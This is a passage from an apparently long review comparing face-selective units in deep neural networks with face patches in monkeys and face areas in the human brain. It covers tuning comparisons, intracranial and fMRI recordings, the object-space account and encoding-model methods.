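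The first experiment, on head orientation and identity, used Freiwald and Tsao's photographs of 25 people. Raman and Hosoya built a similarity matrix from the responses of each layer's face units. In layers 3 and 5, the photographs that drew similar responses mostly showed different people facing the same way, as in ML. In layer 7, they showed the same person from different angles, as in AM.

Raman and Hosoya then correlated the network's matrices with those from the monkeys. The correlations were 0.56 between layer 3 and ML, 0.55 between layer 5 and ML, and 0.53 between layer 7 and AM. These are moderate, since 0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation. There was little sign of a separate AL-like stage. Layers 3 and 5 correlated with AL (0.51) almost as strongly as with ML, and they treated left and right full profiles alike but not left and right half-profiles.

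The same monkey study had tested small pictures. For each layer, Raman and Hosoya found the smallest size, as a fraction of the original, at which the average response to faces was more than 1.4 times the response to objects. This size was about 1/8 for all three patches and 1/4 for layer 7, the closest layer. They showed the network no pictures smaller than a quarter of the full width, so layer 7 may be as tolerant of size as the patches.

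The second experiment separated a face's shape from its appearance. Shape means the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. Appearance means what still differs between faces after software has morphed them so that their landmarks line up, such as skin tone and shading. Raman and Hosoya described each face with 25 numbers for shape and 25 for appearance, and generated 2,000 faces by choosing the numbers at random. For each unit, they averaged the 50 numbers over all the faces, giving more weight to faces that drew a stronger response. If S is the length of the shape part of this average and A is the length of the appearance part, the shape preference index is

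SPI = (S − A) / (S + A)

The average index was 0.29 in ML, where cells mostly prefer shape, and −0.19 in AM, where they mostly prefer appearance. Layer 7 averaged −0.27, much closer to AM than to ML. No layer came near ML; the highest average was 0.12, in layer 1. At that value, the shape part is about 1.3 times as long as the appearance part, compared with 1.8 times in ML.

Raman and Hosoya repeated the procedure with faces in profile to see whether units preferred the same features from both angles. The correlation between the two sets of preferences rose from 0.08 in layer 1 to 0.22 in layer 7, approaching AM's 0.31.

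The other two experiments used cartoons and concerned only ML. One varied 19 features of a cartoon face, such as the distance between the eyes and the size of the irises. Most ML cells respond to changes in only a few of these features, usually large ones such as the width of the face. Units in the upper layers responded to more features, including small ones around the mouth and nose that ML cells do not respond to.

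The last experiment divided a face into 11 parts and gave each a random brightness. Many ML cells respond more strongly when one particular part is lighter than another, most often when one of the two is an eye or the nose. For a given pair, different cells respond more strongly when the same part is lighter. The network's units were mostly sensitive to the contrast between the forehead and other parts, probably because the forehead covers the largest area.

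| Property of ML | Best-matching layers | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Head orientation and identity | 3 and 5 | Correlation of 0.56 and 0.55 |
| Tolerance of small pictures | 7 | 1/4, against 1/8 in ML |
| Preference for shape | 1 | 0.12, against 0.29 in ML |
| Number of cartoon features per cell | 1 | Cosine similarity of 0.82 |
| Contrast between parts of the face | None | Cosine similarity below 0.51, no better than chance |

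Cosine similarity is 1 when two distributions have the same shape. AM resembled the higher layers on every property tested. ML resembled low layers on some properties and middle or high layers on others, and no layer matched it on all of them.

### Why a mismatch says more than a match

Raman and Hosoya did no fitting in these experiments. They argue that comparing tuning directly is better at ruling a model out than at confirming it. A layer that works like ML must reproduce ML's tuning, so a clear failure counts against it, but a match is weaker evidence because other mechanisms can produce the same tuning. For example, layer 1 units detect simple local patterns, yet they resembled ML in how many cartoon features each responded to. Moving an eye or widening a face shifts edges in the picture, which is enough to change an edge detector's response. Direct comparisons are also affected by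 any bias in the monkey experiments' hand-picked pictures, a problem that fitting avoids.

The mismatch with ML persisted when Raman and Hosoya changed AlexNet-Face's depth and number of filters, and when they tested VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained on faces. They found a similar but weaker pattern in the ordinary AlexNet and in a network trained to classify flowers. The flower network is not a fully independent test, since it is a version of AlexNet with further training on flowers.

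The mismatch has two possible explanations. Raman and Hosoya point out that the monkey experiments may have sampled different groups of cells within ML, in which case no single layer would have to match all the results. The cartoons could also be a poor test of a network trained on photographs. Janini and Cichy found that face units respond poorly to line drawings, whereas face cells respond well to cartoons. But the test of shape preference used realistic faces, and no layer matched ML on that test either.

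### Generative models

Raman and Hosoya suspect that the networks lack ML's preference for shape because they were trained only to classify, and shape may not help much with that. A generative model instead represents a picture by the causes that could have produced it, such as a face's shape and the direction it is facing.

In one such model, by Yildirim and colleagues, a graphics program draws faces from parameters describing the face and the scene, and a feedforward network learns to recover those parameters from the picture. According to Raman and Hosoya, three of the network's layers resembled ML, AL and AM respectively in their tuning to view and identity, and did so better than standard networks. The model might also pass the shape test, since a network that has to recover a face's shape can't discard it, but the comparison covered only view and identity.

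Another family of generative models uses variational autoencoders. An encoder compresses each picture x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training minimizes

L = reconstruction error + β × D(q(z|x), p(z))

where q(z|x) is the range of values the encoder considers plausible for the picture, p(z) is a simple reference distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first departs from the second. The standard version sets β to 1. A β-VAE uses a larger value, which tends to make each number capture a separate property, such as head angle or skin tone. Researchers can then compare single units with single neurons, without fitting a mixture of units.

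Hosoya extended the variational autoencoder into a model that explains several properties of both ML and AM. Sparse coding, which describes each face with as few active features as possible, reproduces most of ML's tuning to cartoon features. These results suggest that classification is the wrong goal for modelling ML, but no single model in Raman and Hosoya's survey reproduces the results of all four experiments.

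### Recordings from people

Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, tested VGG-Face using recordings from people with epilepsy who had electrodes placed inside their brains to find where their seizures began. Each electrode contact picks up the combined activity of many neurons. Of 8,916 contacts in 61 patients, 96 in 33 patients responded more to faces than to places and abstract patterns. This criterion for face selectivity is lenient, because a contact that responded just as strongly to animals or bodies could meet it.

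The patients saw one or two of three picture sets, each with ten faces. For each pair of faces in a set, Grossman and colleagues measured how much the responses differed in the brain and in each layer of VGG-Face. If the network and the brain organize faces alike, pairs that produce very different responses in one should also do so in the other.

With the three sets pooled, the distances matched significantly in five layers, from pool4 to pool5. They did not match in the early layers or in the fully connected layers at the top. A network with random weights showed almost no match, but VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face and learned to categorize objects, gave a similar pattern to VGG-Face. A network therefore needs training to organize faces as these contacts do, but not necessarily training in face recognition.

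Grossman and colleagues call these layers intermediate, which seems to conflict with the match between AM and the top of AlexNet-Face. Part of the conflict comes from naming. VGG-Face has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and pool5 comes after the last convolutional layer, so it corresponds to the pooled output of AlexNet's conv5, which is already a late layer. The real disagreement is whether the fully connected layers also match.

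The two studies also recorded from different places. Most of the human contacts were in or near the occipital face area and the FFA, and few if any were in the more anterior regions that might correspond to AM. ML's tuning to view and identity matched that of layers 3 and 5, so the human result fits the two proposed pairings, each of which matches ML with the occipital face area or the FFA. However, Grossman and colleagues found no difference between the occipital contacts and those further forward, so they saw no sign of a progression from one layer to the next.

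They also tested whether the matching layers represent a person or a particular picture. They showed the network other photographs of the same people and compared its responses with the patients' responses to the originals. The match was weaker when the heads were turned by 45 degrees and disappeared at 90 degrees. Removing the background or the colour had no significant effect. The experiment shows that these layers of VGG-Face depend on viewpoint, but it doesn't show whether the human face areas do, because the patients never saw the turned faces.

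The sample was also small. Ten faces make 45 pairs, and the match in the third set, which had 23 contacts, was not significant after correction for the number of layers tested. Most of the contacts were in the left hemisphere, although the right usually dominates in face perception.

### Neurons that prefer particular people

In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) compared a VGG-16 trained to recognize faces with two stages of the brain, using 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. They looked for identity-selective units, whose average response differed significantly between people (p < 0.01 in an analysis of variance). Identity selectivity differs from face selectivity, since a unit could distinguish between people and still respond more to chairs than to any of them.

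Wang and colleagues recorded from 53 sites in a monkey's IT cortex and from 667 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of eight patients. These two structures lie deep in the temporal lobe and are involved in emotion and memory. Of the 667 neurons, 76 (11%) were identity-selective. The researchers compared distances between faces, much as Grossman and colleagues had done, but first averaged the responses to the ten photographs of each person.

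The monkey's IT cortex matched the intermediate to later layers, and the match weakened towards the top. The match with the human neurons grew steadily through the layers and peaked at the output layer. It also appeared later, about 250 milliseconds after a picture came on, compared with about 50 milliseconds in the monkey. This is the order expected in a hierarchy, with the output layer corresponding to a stage beyond the visual cortex.

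This supports the idea that Grossman and colleagues found no match in the top layers because they recorded too early in the hierarchy. It doesn't explain why AM matches the top layers in Raman and Hosoya's experiments, since AM is also in IT. A possible reason is that Wang and colleagues recorded from central and anterior IT without separating the face patches, which would have mixed AM-like cells with others.

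Many units and neurons responded to several people. For 25% of these multiple-identity units in fc6 and 37% in fc7, the network represented the preferred faces as similar, so they fell within a single region of a map of facial features. Each region covered about 5% to 6% of the map. Cao and colleagues (2025) later found the same kind of coding in a much larger human sample, 3,581 neurons from 19 patients, and the regions predicted how the neurons would respond to new faces. These neurons seem to group people by appearance, even though they lie in areas known for representing identity.

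### Face cells in a space of objects

Neurons in IT appear to use a simpler code. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) describes it with the equation

r = c · f + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, f is a list of a face's feature values, c is a list of the cell's weights for those features, and c₀ is a constant. The weights define a direction among all possible faces, called the cell's preferred axis, and the response depends only on how far along that axis a face lies. Suppose a cell has weights of 3 and 1 for two features and a constant of 5. A face with feature values of 2 and −1 gives a response of 6 − 1 + 5 = 10. A face with values of 1 and 2 gives 3 + 2 + 5 = 10, so this cell's response doesn't distinguish the two faces, but the combined responses of cells with different axes can.

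The object-space account extends this idea to everything a monkey might see. Its features come from a late layer of a network trained on objects, so a face, a chair and a pineapple are all points in the same space. On this account, a face cell is a cell whose axis points towards the part of the space that faces occupy, and nothing in the cell is specific to faces. Shi and colleagues explain that the account also covers other cells in IT, and that the space's two main dimensions are mapped across the cortex.

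If this is right, a face cell's responses to objects should predict how strongly it prefers faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* by showing monkeys hundreds of objects while recording in and around the face patches. The responses to objects were graded and predicted how face-selective each site was. They also provided information about the cells' tuning that responses to faces did not.

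Information in networks trained on general objects explained this link between the responses to objects and to faces, which colour and simple shape properties could not, and explained it better than information in networks trained to classify faces. This helps to explain why AlexNet and VGG-16 resemble face areas without having learned to tell people apart. A network trained only on faces can do its task without representing much about how a clock differs from a shoe, but face cells respond differently to such objects.

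The same approach works for pictures of objects in which people see illusory faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) reports that face cells respond to these pictures mainly because of the objects' parts, such as the dark holes in a leather belt or the roundness of an egg yolk. The parts don't have to be arranged like a face. A model fitted only to pictures without real or illusory faces still predicted which illusory faces would excite the cells.

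In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), Bardon and colleagues evolved images for individual neurons in a process similar to selective breeding. A computer generates a set of pictures, keeps the ones that excite the neuron most, combines and alters them, and repeats the cycle many times. The images evolved for face neurons strongly excited those neurons, but people consistently judged the images to be distinct from real faces and rated them only slightly more face-like than images evolved for other neurons.

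With natural pictures, the neurons responded more strongly the more face-like people found the picture. This relationship did not hold for the evolved images. In *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, Bardon asks whether the neurons respond to faces as a category or to visual features found in faces. The results with evolved images support the second description.

They also fit the object-space account. A cell that follows the equation above has no ideal stimulus, because its response keeps rising along the axis. An artificial image could lie as far along the axis as real faces do, or further, without having the other features that make something look like a face. Other neurons in the visual cortex are similarly hard to label. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck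 and a bridge.

Face cells are still face-selective, in that they respond much more to faces than to almost any other natural picture. Researchers disagree about what computation produces this preference. The leading explanation comes from the networks, which are also the model to be tested.

### A neural code that changes

The object-space account also predicts that a cell should have the same preferred axis whether researchers measure it with faces or objects. Shi and colleagues tested this in ML and AM. They described each picture with 60 numbers derived from AlexNet's fc6, then calculated two axes for every cell, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces.

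Each cell's face axis and object axis were almost unrelated. The weights for faces and for objects correlated at only 0.16 on the main dimension of the space and at −0.07 on the second. The object axes all pointed roughly towards the region where faces lie, but the face axes pointed in many directions. Neither axis explained any of the variation in a cell's responses to the other category.

Shi and colleagues found the explanation when they recalculated the axes for successive 20-millisecond windows. The face and object axes agreed between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Then the face axis changed, and in 62% of ML cells it clearly reversed on the two main dimensions. The object axis stayed the same throughout. At first, a cell responds more strongly to pictures that look more like a face. After the change, it responds to features that distinguish one face from another,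 such as the shape of the chin or the distance between the eyes.

Some pictures of animal bodies with the heads greyed out excited the cells more than certain faces did, but only the faces triggered the switch, so a strong response alone did not cause it. Monkey faces triggered it as reliably as human faces, dog faces did so less consistently, and illusory faces had a weaker effect.

The later code contains more information about who is in the picture. Shi and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct faces from the cells' activity. With enough cells, reconstructions from the later phase were easier to identify than those from the earlier phase. A decoder trained on one phase failed completely on the other, which is strong evidence that the code changed between phases.

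A single forward pass through AlexNet can't reproduce this, because each unit in a feedforward network gives only one response to each picture and so can't change its tuning while the picture stays the same. Shi and colleagues confirmed that the face and object axes of fc6 units are correlated. That comparison is less decisive than the difference in timing, because fc6 supplied the features that define the space, and a unit in a deeper layer could in principle have different axes for faces and objects.

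The switch came later in AM than in ML, so feedback from AM is unlikely to cause it in ML. Shi and colleagues think that connections between neighbouring cells cause it. They showed that mutual inhibition can reverse an axis in a simple recurrent network, whose units influence one another over time. In *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, published by The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University who was not involved in the work, said that the result fits with changes of code in other sensory systems and that neuroscientists should give up the idea of fixed tuning.

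The findings partly reconcile the object-space account with the older view that the brain has special machinery for faces, because the general code describes the first 100 milliseconds well and a face-specific code follows. They also complicate the earlier comparisons with networks. A monkey experiment that averages a cell's firing over a longer period mixes the two codes, and it is unclear which one a network layer should match. This mixing could explain some of the mismatch between ML and AlexNet-Face, but no one has yet rerun the four experiments separately for each phase. Grossman and colleagues looked for a change over time and found that the same layers matched throughout, but their 200-millisecond windows were too long to isolate a switch that takes less than 20 milliseconds.

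### Predicting in both directions

Fitting studies usually measure how well a network's units predict neurons. In *Reverse predictivity for bidirectional comparison of neural networks and biological brains*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar also measured how well neurons predict the units. York University announced the results in *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Muzellec and Kar used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including faces, bears and chairs, against varied backgrounds, plus 300 drawings and other stylized versions.

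The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the units poorly. Muzellec and Kar found no such gap when they compared neurons from one brain with neurons from another. They therefore concluded that the gap arose because the networks contain features the brain doesn't use, and not just because a few hundred neurons can't capture thousands of units. The units that the neurons predicted well were also better at predicting human behaviour.

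A network's units can therefore predict neural responses well even if many of them don't resemble neurons, because the regression gives little weight to units that don't help the prediction. The announcement gives no separate result for face-selective units, so they may or may not be among the units that neurons predict well. Using face-patch neurons to predict the responses of face-selective units would show whether they are.

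The gap is not inevitable. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, narrowed it by changing how they trained a ResNet-50. They ranked the dimensions of a layer's activity by how much variation each explained, and added a penalty to training that made the shares fall off more steeply:

λ_i ∝ i^(−α)

where λ_i is the share of the i-th dimension and a larger α means a steeper fall. With the steepest falls, the share of the units' variation that 168 recording sites in macaque IT could predict rose from 12% to 29%.

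The cost was a poorer fit in the usual direction. Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss as modest, but their own figures suggest otherwise. They combine the two scores, F for predicting neurons and R for predicting units, into an index:

2FR / (F + R)

The index rose from about 20% to 31% while R rose from 12% to 29%, so F must have fallen to about 33%, probably from more than 40%. Some of the improvement may also have come from making the network simpler, because activity that varies along fewer dimensions is easier to predict from any source. The experiment covered one layer of one kind of network.

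Testing both directions still leaves open how flexible the fitted mapping should be. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes the strictest kind of mapping that can still accurately relate one animal's neural responses to another's. A network would pass if, under that kind of mapping, its responses could not be distinguished from those of another animal. For face patches, this would keep the main strength of fitting, that it works with any pictures, and add some of the strictness of Raman and Hosoya's direct comparison of tuning.

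More accurate networks won't necessarily do better on such tests. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre report that the match between networks and primate vision used to improve as networks became more accurate, but has levelled off and in some cases declined. AlexNet's age is therefore less of a drawback than it might seem. However, the four monkey experiments would need to be rerun on current networks to show whether the same is true of face patches.

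## Comparison with fMRI-defined regions in the human brain

Surgeons place electrodes in people's brains only for medical reasons, so most comparisons between networks and the human face areas rely on fMRI. The main source of data is the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a set of scans of eight people who together viewed over 70,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Two research groups have used it to compare selective units with the brain regions they are supposed to resemble. One concluded that a single network can account for the face, place, body and word regions, while the other concluded that selectivity in networks is fundamentally different from selectivity in the brain.

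### Predicting a voxel from many units

A voxel covers hundreds of thousands of cells, so there is no reason to expect any one unit to match it. Researchers instead fit an encoding model, which predicts the voxel's response to a picture as a weighted sum of the responses of many units:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

Here x₁ to x_k are the units' responses, w₁ to w_k are their weights, b is a constant and ŷ is the predicted response. The researchers choose the weights using one set of pictures and test the predictions on another.

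A layer such as fc6 has 4,096 units, often more than the number of pictures available for fitting. An ordinary regression could then match every training response exactly, noise included, and do badly on new pictures. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which minimizes

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

The first sum runs over the pictures and the second over the units. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, so chance patterns in the training pictures have less influence.

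Much of an encoding model's success comes from the fitting. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, found that networks with different architectures did equally well once trained and fitted. A high score is therefore weak evidence that one network is more like the brain than another.

A weighted sum can even predict a face area from units that don't respond to faces. Take an imaginary scene unit and an imaginary voxel in the FFA:

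| Picture | Scene unit | FFA voxel | 2 − 0.1 × scene unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Person in a street | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Empty valley | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The prediction is perfect even though the unit does not respond to the portrait. It works because the weight is negative and photographs with a lot of scenery tend to have small faces or none. Prince and colleagues found the same thing with real data. When they put no restrictions on the weights, the face, scene, body and word units in an AlexNet trained without labels all predicted the selective regions reasonably well, whether or not the units and regions preferred the same category.

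### Sparse positive encoding

To prevent this, Prince and colleagues allowed only units with the matching preference into each model, so they predicted face areas from face units and scene areas from scene units. They also required every weight to be zero or positive, and replaced the ridge penalty with one called the lasso. The weights then minimize

(1/2n) Σ(y − ŷ)² + αΣw, with every w ≥ 0

where n is the number of pictures. Ridge regression shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them zero. The lasso sets a unit's weight to exactly zero if the unit adds too little, which makes the model sparse. The simplest case is a model with one unit, where the unit and the voxel both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r. The best weight is then

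w = max(0, r − α)

Prince and colleagues set α to 0.1 for their trained networks. In the simple case, a unit that correlates with the voxel at 0.5 would get a weight of 0.4. Units that correlate at 0.08 or −0.5 would get a weight of zero, so the scene unit in the table would be excluded.

They defend the ban on negative weights partly by noting that the ReLU passes only positive activity to the next layer. That argument is incomplete because the next layer can itself give a scene unit a negative weight, so that a face unit becomes more active when the scene unit stops responding. Inhibitory connections in the brain could do something similar. The ban is easier to defend as a way to make the fit interpretable. If face units can predict the FFA's responses without negative weights, some of them must respond to roughly the same pictures as the FFA does.

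### Fits to the face, place and body areas

For each of the eight people, Prince and colleagues fitted the weights with 1,000 photographs and used another 1,000 to choose the best layer. They then predicted the responses of 11 regions to 515 photographs that all eight people had seen, and scored the predictions in two ways. The first score is the correlation, across photographs, between the region's predicted and measured mean responses. The second compares predicted and measured similarity matrices, which record how similar the patterns of activity across the region's voxels are for each of the 132,355 pairs of photographs.

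| Region | Units used | Mean responses | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA-1 (one of two parts of the FFA) | Face | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| PPA | Scene | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| EBA | Body | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| VWFA-1 (part of the visual word form area) | Word | 0.28 | 0.41 |

These are averages over the eight people. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for 34% of the variation in the mean response of FFA-1, and 0.69 accounts for 48% in the PPA. Units from several middle and high layers did about equally well, so the fits don't match a region to a particular layer.

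Under the sparse positive rules, the best units for a region were nearly always those with the matching preference. Selective units from an untrained network and two simple descriptions of the edges in each picture did much worse, and explained almost nothing about the response patterns. Across the 11 regions, the trained network was significantly better than these three alternatives in 31 of 33 comparisons of mean responses and 29 of 33 comparisons of response patterns.

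Prince and colleagues also trained an AlexNet to recognize 3,372 people from photographs of their faces. After they trained a simple classifier on its output, it distinguished new identities with about 84% accuracy. But it predicted FFA-1 less well than the face units from the general network did, with correlations of 0.32 for mean responses and 0.16 for patterns. It also did worse than those units at predicting the other two face areas they tested.

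The test photographs probably explain much of this gap. They show streets, kitchens, animals and sports as well as people, so the FFA's response to them must depend heavily on whether they contain a face and how prominent it is. Training a network only on faces does not require it to distinguish faces from other objects. The comparison was also slightly uneven. The researchers used only units selected by a face localizer from the general network, but fitted the face-trained network from whole layers, which may include many units that respond similarly to faces and other objects.

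Prince and colleagues did not test whether the general network also explains how the FFA's response varies from one face to another. They acknowledge that this might require training on faces, since networks trained only to categorize objects are poor at telling individuals apart. But they also cite Chang and colleagues' recordings from monkey face patches, where general networks did better than face-trained ones even though all 2,100 pictures were of faces.

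### Another person's brain as the standard

In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) used the similarity between one person's responses and another's as a benchmark, which is harder to meet than outperforming an untrained network. They used a standard fMRI localizer to pick out selective units in 35 networks, then compared these units with nine selective regions in the same eight people, also using 515 NSD photographs.

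| Measure | Person to person (median) | Network to person (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean responses | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Patterns | 0.47 | 0.21 |

No network reached the brain-to-brain ceiling in any region on either measure. Judging roughly by squared correlations, the typical network accounted for about 31% of the variation in mean responses, compared with about 50% for another person's brain. For patterns, the figures were 4% and 22%.

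The ceiling set by the correlation between people may even be too low. Suppose 80% of the variation in each person's measured responses is repeatable and the rest is noise. If two people's brains responded identically apart from the noise, their measured responses would correlate at 0.80. A perfect model has no measurement noise, so it would correlate with either person at √0.80, or about 0.89. A network that scores below the person-to-person correlation is therefore even further below the score of a perfect model.

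Dipani and Ratan Murty also ran lesion tests, measuring how well the network predicted brain responses. Selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting a region's responses. Predictions did not collapse when these units were removed, and the units were not enough on their own.

The networks' errors followed a pattern. The selective units failed to reproduce three robust features of the brain's responses:

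- **Animal faces:** The FFA responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones.
- **People in scenes:** The PPA responds less to a scene if there are people in it.
- **Clothing:** The EBA, which prefers bodies, is only weakly sensitive to clothing.

Training could explain some of this. ImageNet's labels distinguish dog breeds but not people, which could lead a network trained on them to represent dog faces and human faces separately. The network must also classify many items of clothing, usually from pictures of people wearing them, so nothing in this training would make its body units insensitive to clothes. The drop in the PPA may instead be due to attention. People in a scanner tend to attend to the people in a photograph, perhaps attending less to the place as a result, and a feedforward network has no equivalent shift in attention. These explanations are conjectures, but researchers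 could test them by changing the training labels or directing participants' attention to the background.

Another group, which includes Hans Op de Beeck of KU Leuven, found a similar mismatch with objects that look like animals, such as a mug shaped like a cow. They report that the human ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain, has a strong tendency to represent these objects as animals, whereas feedforward networks do not.

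Newer networks may not explain fMRI responses better than older ones. Diaz and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet with several leading models, using fMRI responses to inanimate objects. AlexNet matched or outperformed them in every region tested. All the models left a substantial share of the repeatable variation unexplained in the front part of the occipitotemporal cortex.

### Why the two studies disagree

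For mean responses, the four correlations in the table of Prince and colleagues' results have a median of 0.53, close to Dipani and Ratan Murty's 0.56. But the two groups use different standards of success. A correlation in the 0.50s is impressive compared with that of an untrained network or a set of edge filters, but disappointing compared with another person's 0.71.

Prince and colleagues asked whether brain-like selectivity can arise without face-specific training. A trained network that resembles the brain in ways simpler models don't is enough to show that it can. The stronger claim that face units respond as the FFA does would require the networks to reach the brain-to-brain ceiling, and they don't.

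The scores for patterns do differ. Prince and colleagues' correlations of 0.41 to 0.47 are about twice the median of 0.21 that Dipani and Ratan Murty report, and close to their brain-to-brain ceiling. The mapping may explain the difference, because Prince and colleagues built their similarity matrices from predicted voxel responses, after choosing weights for each voxel separately. Such fitting can greatly increase the similarity between two systems, as Raman and Hosoya noted about a comparison with IT. Dipani and Ratan Murty's conference abstract does not specify the mapping, but if they compared the units' own patterns with the brain's, one would expect lower scores.

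The mapping also affects whether the selective units seem necessary. With unrestricted weights, other units can predict the FFA in their place, as the scene unit did in the imaginary example. Prince and colleagues' results with unrestricted weights therefore agree with the finding that face units aren't needed. Under sparse positive encoding, the matching units were nearly always the best predictors, so removing them would probably reduce prediction accuracy more. But the matching units could predict better than other groups of units and still not reach the ceiling.

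The photographs allow a high correlation to coexist with the specific errors that Dipani and Ratan Murty found. Suppose half of a set of photographs contain a face, and a region's mean response is 2 to those and 1 to the others. Within each half, responses vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference between the halves contributes a variance of 0.25, and the variation within them contributes 0.36. A model that only detected whether a face was present would score

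r = √(0.25 / (0.25 + 0.36)) = 0.64

This is higher than the fit to FFA-1, yet the model would miss every difference between faces. A single correlation over a varied set of photographs mostly measures whether a model gets the broad categories right. Dipani and Ratan Murty could find errors within the categories because they looked at individual pictures.

The results suggest that the units share the regions' broad preferences but little of their finer structure. Testing the 35 networks with sparse positive encoding and comparing the results with the brain-to-brain ceiling would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the mapping.

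### Photographs of people

Leaving out the photographs that are easy to tell apart makes the test harder. Van Dyck and Dobs used only NSD photographs that contained people, about 5,000 for each of the eight participants. They wanted to know whether the face, body and mixed units in their AlexNet each explain something about the brain that the others don't.

They fitted all three kinds of unit together with sparse positive encoding, using equal numbers of each, and then calculated semi-partial correlations. These measure how well the part of one predictor that is unrelated to the others correlates with the voxel. With two predictors, the formula is

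sr = (r_y1 − r_y2 × r_12) / √(1 − r_12²)

where r_y1 and r_y2 are each predictor's correlations with the voxel and r_12 is their correlation with each other. If face units predict a voxel at 0.5, body units predict it at 0.4 and the two predictions correlate at 0.6, then the face units' own contribution is (0.5 − 0.24) / 0.8, or about 0.33. Much of the original 0.5 was information that the body units also had.

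Face units made the largest unique contribution in face areas, and body units made the largest in body areas. Mixed units contributed about equally to both. These results support the idea that the units' preferences correspond to differences between brain regions, even among pictures that all show people. They also suggest that mixed units capture something that face and body units together do not.

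The evidence is limited because Van Dyck and Dobs did not compare the fits with a brain-to-brain ceiling. They also defined the brain areas with a lenient threshold (t above 2), so some voxels in a "face area" may have preferred faces only slightly. Photographs of people usually show a face and a body together, so it is hard to tell which drives a voxel's response.

### Moving faces

The fits are far weaker when every stimulus is a face. In *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, Jiahui, Feilong and colleagues (2023) scanned people as they watched 707 four-second video clips of unfamiliar faces that varied in age, gender, ethnicity, expression and head direction. The researchers compared the brain's similarity matrices with those from three networks trained on faces and two trained on objects. They used all the units in each layer and fitted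 no weights in their main analysis.

None of the correlations between a network layer and a face area reached 0.1. The brain's matrices were fairly consistent across participants, with an average reliability of about 0.4 in the face areas and over 0.7 in some, so noise can't account for the low correlations. If 40% of the variation is repeatable, a correlation of 0.1 would explain 1% of the total and 2.5% of the repeatable part. Jiahui and colleagues report 3% at most.

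The researchers checked whether their method explained the poor fit. Letting the features have different weights gave similar results, and comparing larger patches of cortex improved the fit only slightly. The brain responses did contain detailed information about the clips. In the face areas towards the back of the brain, the researchers could use other people's brain activity to identify which clip a person was watching with over 80% accuracy.

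Late convolutional layers correlated best with the face areas. In the networks trained on faces, their correlations were more than five times those of the final fully connected layers, which do the most to distinguish one person from another. Grossman and colleagues had likewise found no match at the top of VGG-Face. Jiahui and colleagues also found no sign that successive layers correspond to successive face areas.

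The same late convolutional layers did match how volunteers arranged the clips on a screen by facial appearance, almost as closely as the volunteers' consistency allowed. This agreement came mostly from gender, age and ethnicity. But the arrangements also correlated with the brain data at less than 0.1, so the face areas must respond strongly to something that neither the networks nor the arrangements captured.

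Movement is an obvious possible explanation for the low correlations. The networks processed each of a clip's 120 frames separately, and the researchers averaged the results. This discards the order of the frames, so a smile that appears and one that fades would give the same result. Jiahui and colleagues also suggest that people judge whether a stranger seems trustworthy, compare the face with ones they know, and shift their attention during the clip. The low correlations therefore don't show that the networks are poor models of the brain's first response to a still face.

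Object-trained networks fitted the brain about as well as face-trained ones here, whereas Prince and colleagues found a large advantage for general training. This supports the view that their result depended on having many pictures without faces. But the correlations here are so low that neither kind of network explains much about how the brain distinguishes one moving face from another.

### Encoding models as substitutes for a scanner

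An encoding model can be useful even if its units don't work like neurons. Once fitted, it can estimate a region's response to millions of pictures, far more than a person could be shown in a scanner. Höfling and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, distinguish between a model as a tool for predicting responses and a model of how the visual cortex computes. They found that models that fit a single region almost equally well could differ sharply in how well they reproduced the pattern of similarities between regions. They conclude that a good fit may be enough for a predictive tool, but that a claim about shared computation needs stronger evidence.

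Ratan Murty and colleagues used encoding models of the FFA, PPA and EBA as tools to screen photographs on a large scale and to synthesize images with the highest possible predicted response. The models predicted responses to new images more accurately than verbal descriptions of the regions or experts' guesses. The synthesized images, like the photographs that ranked highest, were unmistakably faces, places or bodies. These results are evidence about the brain's preferences rather than about face-selective units, because a model of this kind can draw on any unit that improves its predictions.

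Adeli, Hwang and colleagues extended the approach to 1,000 regions covering the whole brain (*In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain*, 2026). Their model replaces the fixed weighted sum with attention, which lets each region draw on different parts of an image depending on its content. It predicted NSD responses significantly better than a linear mapping did. For each region, they selected or generated the images with the highest predicted responses, then averaged numerical summaries of those images to produce a label.

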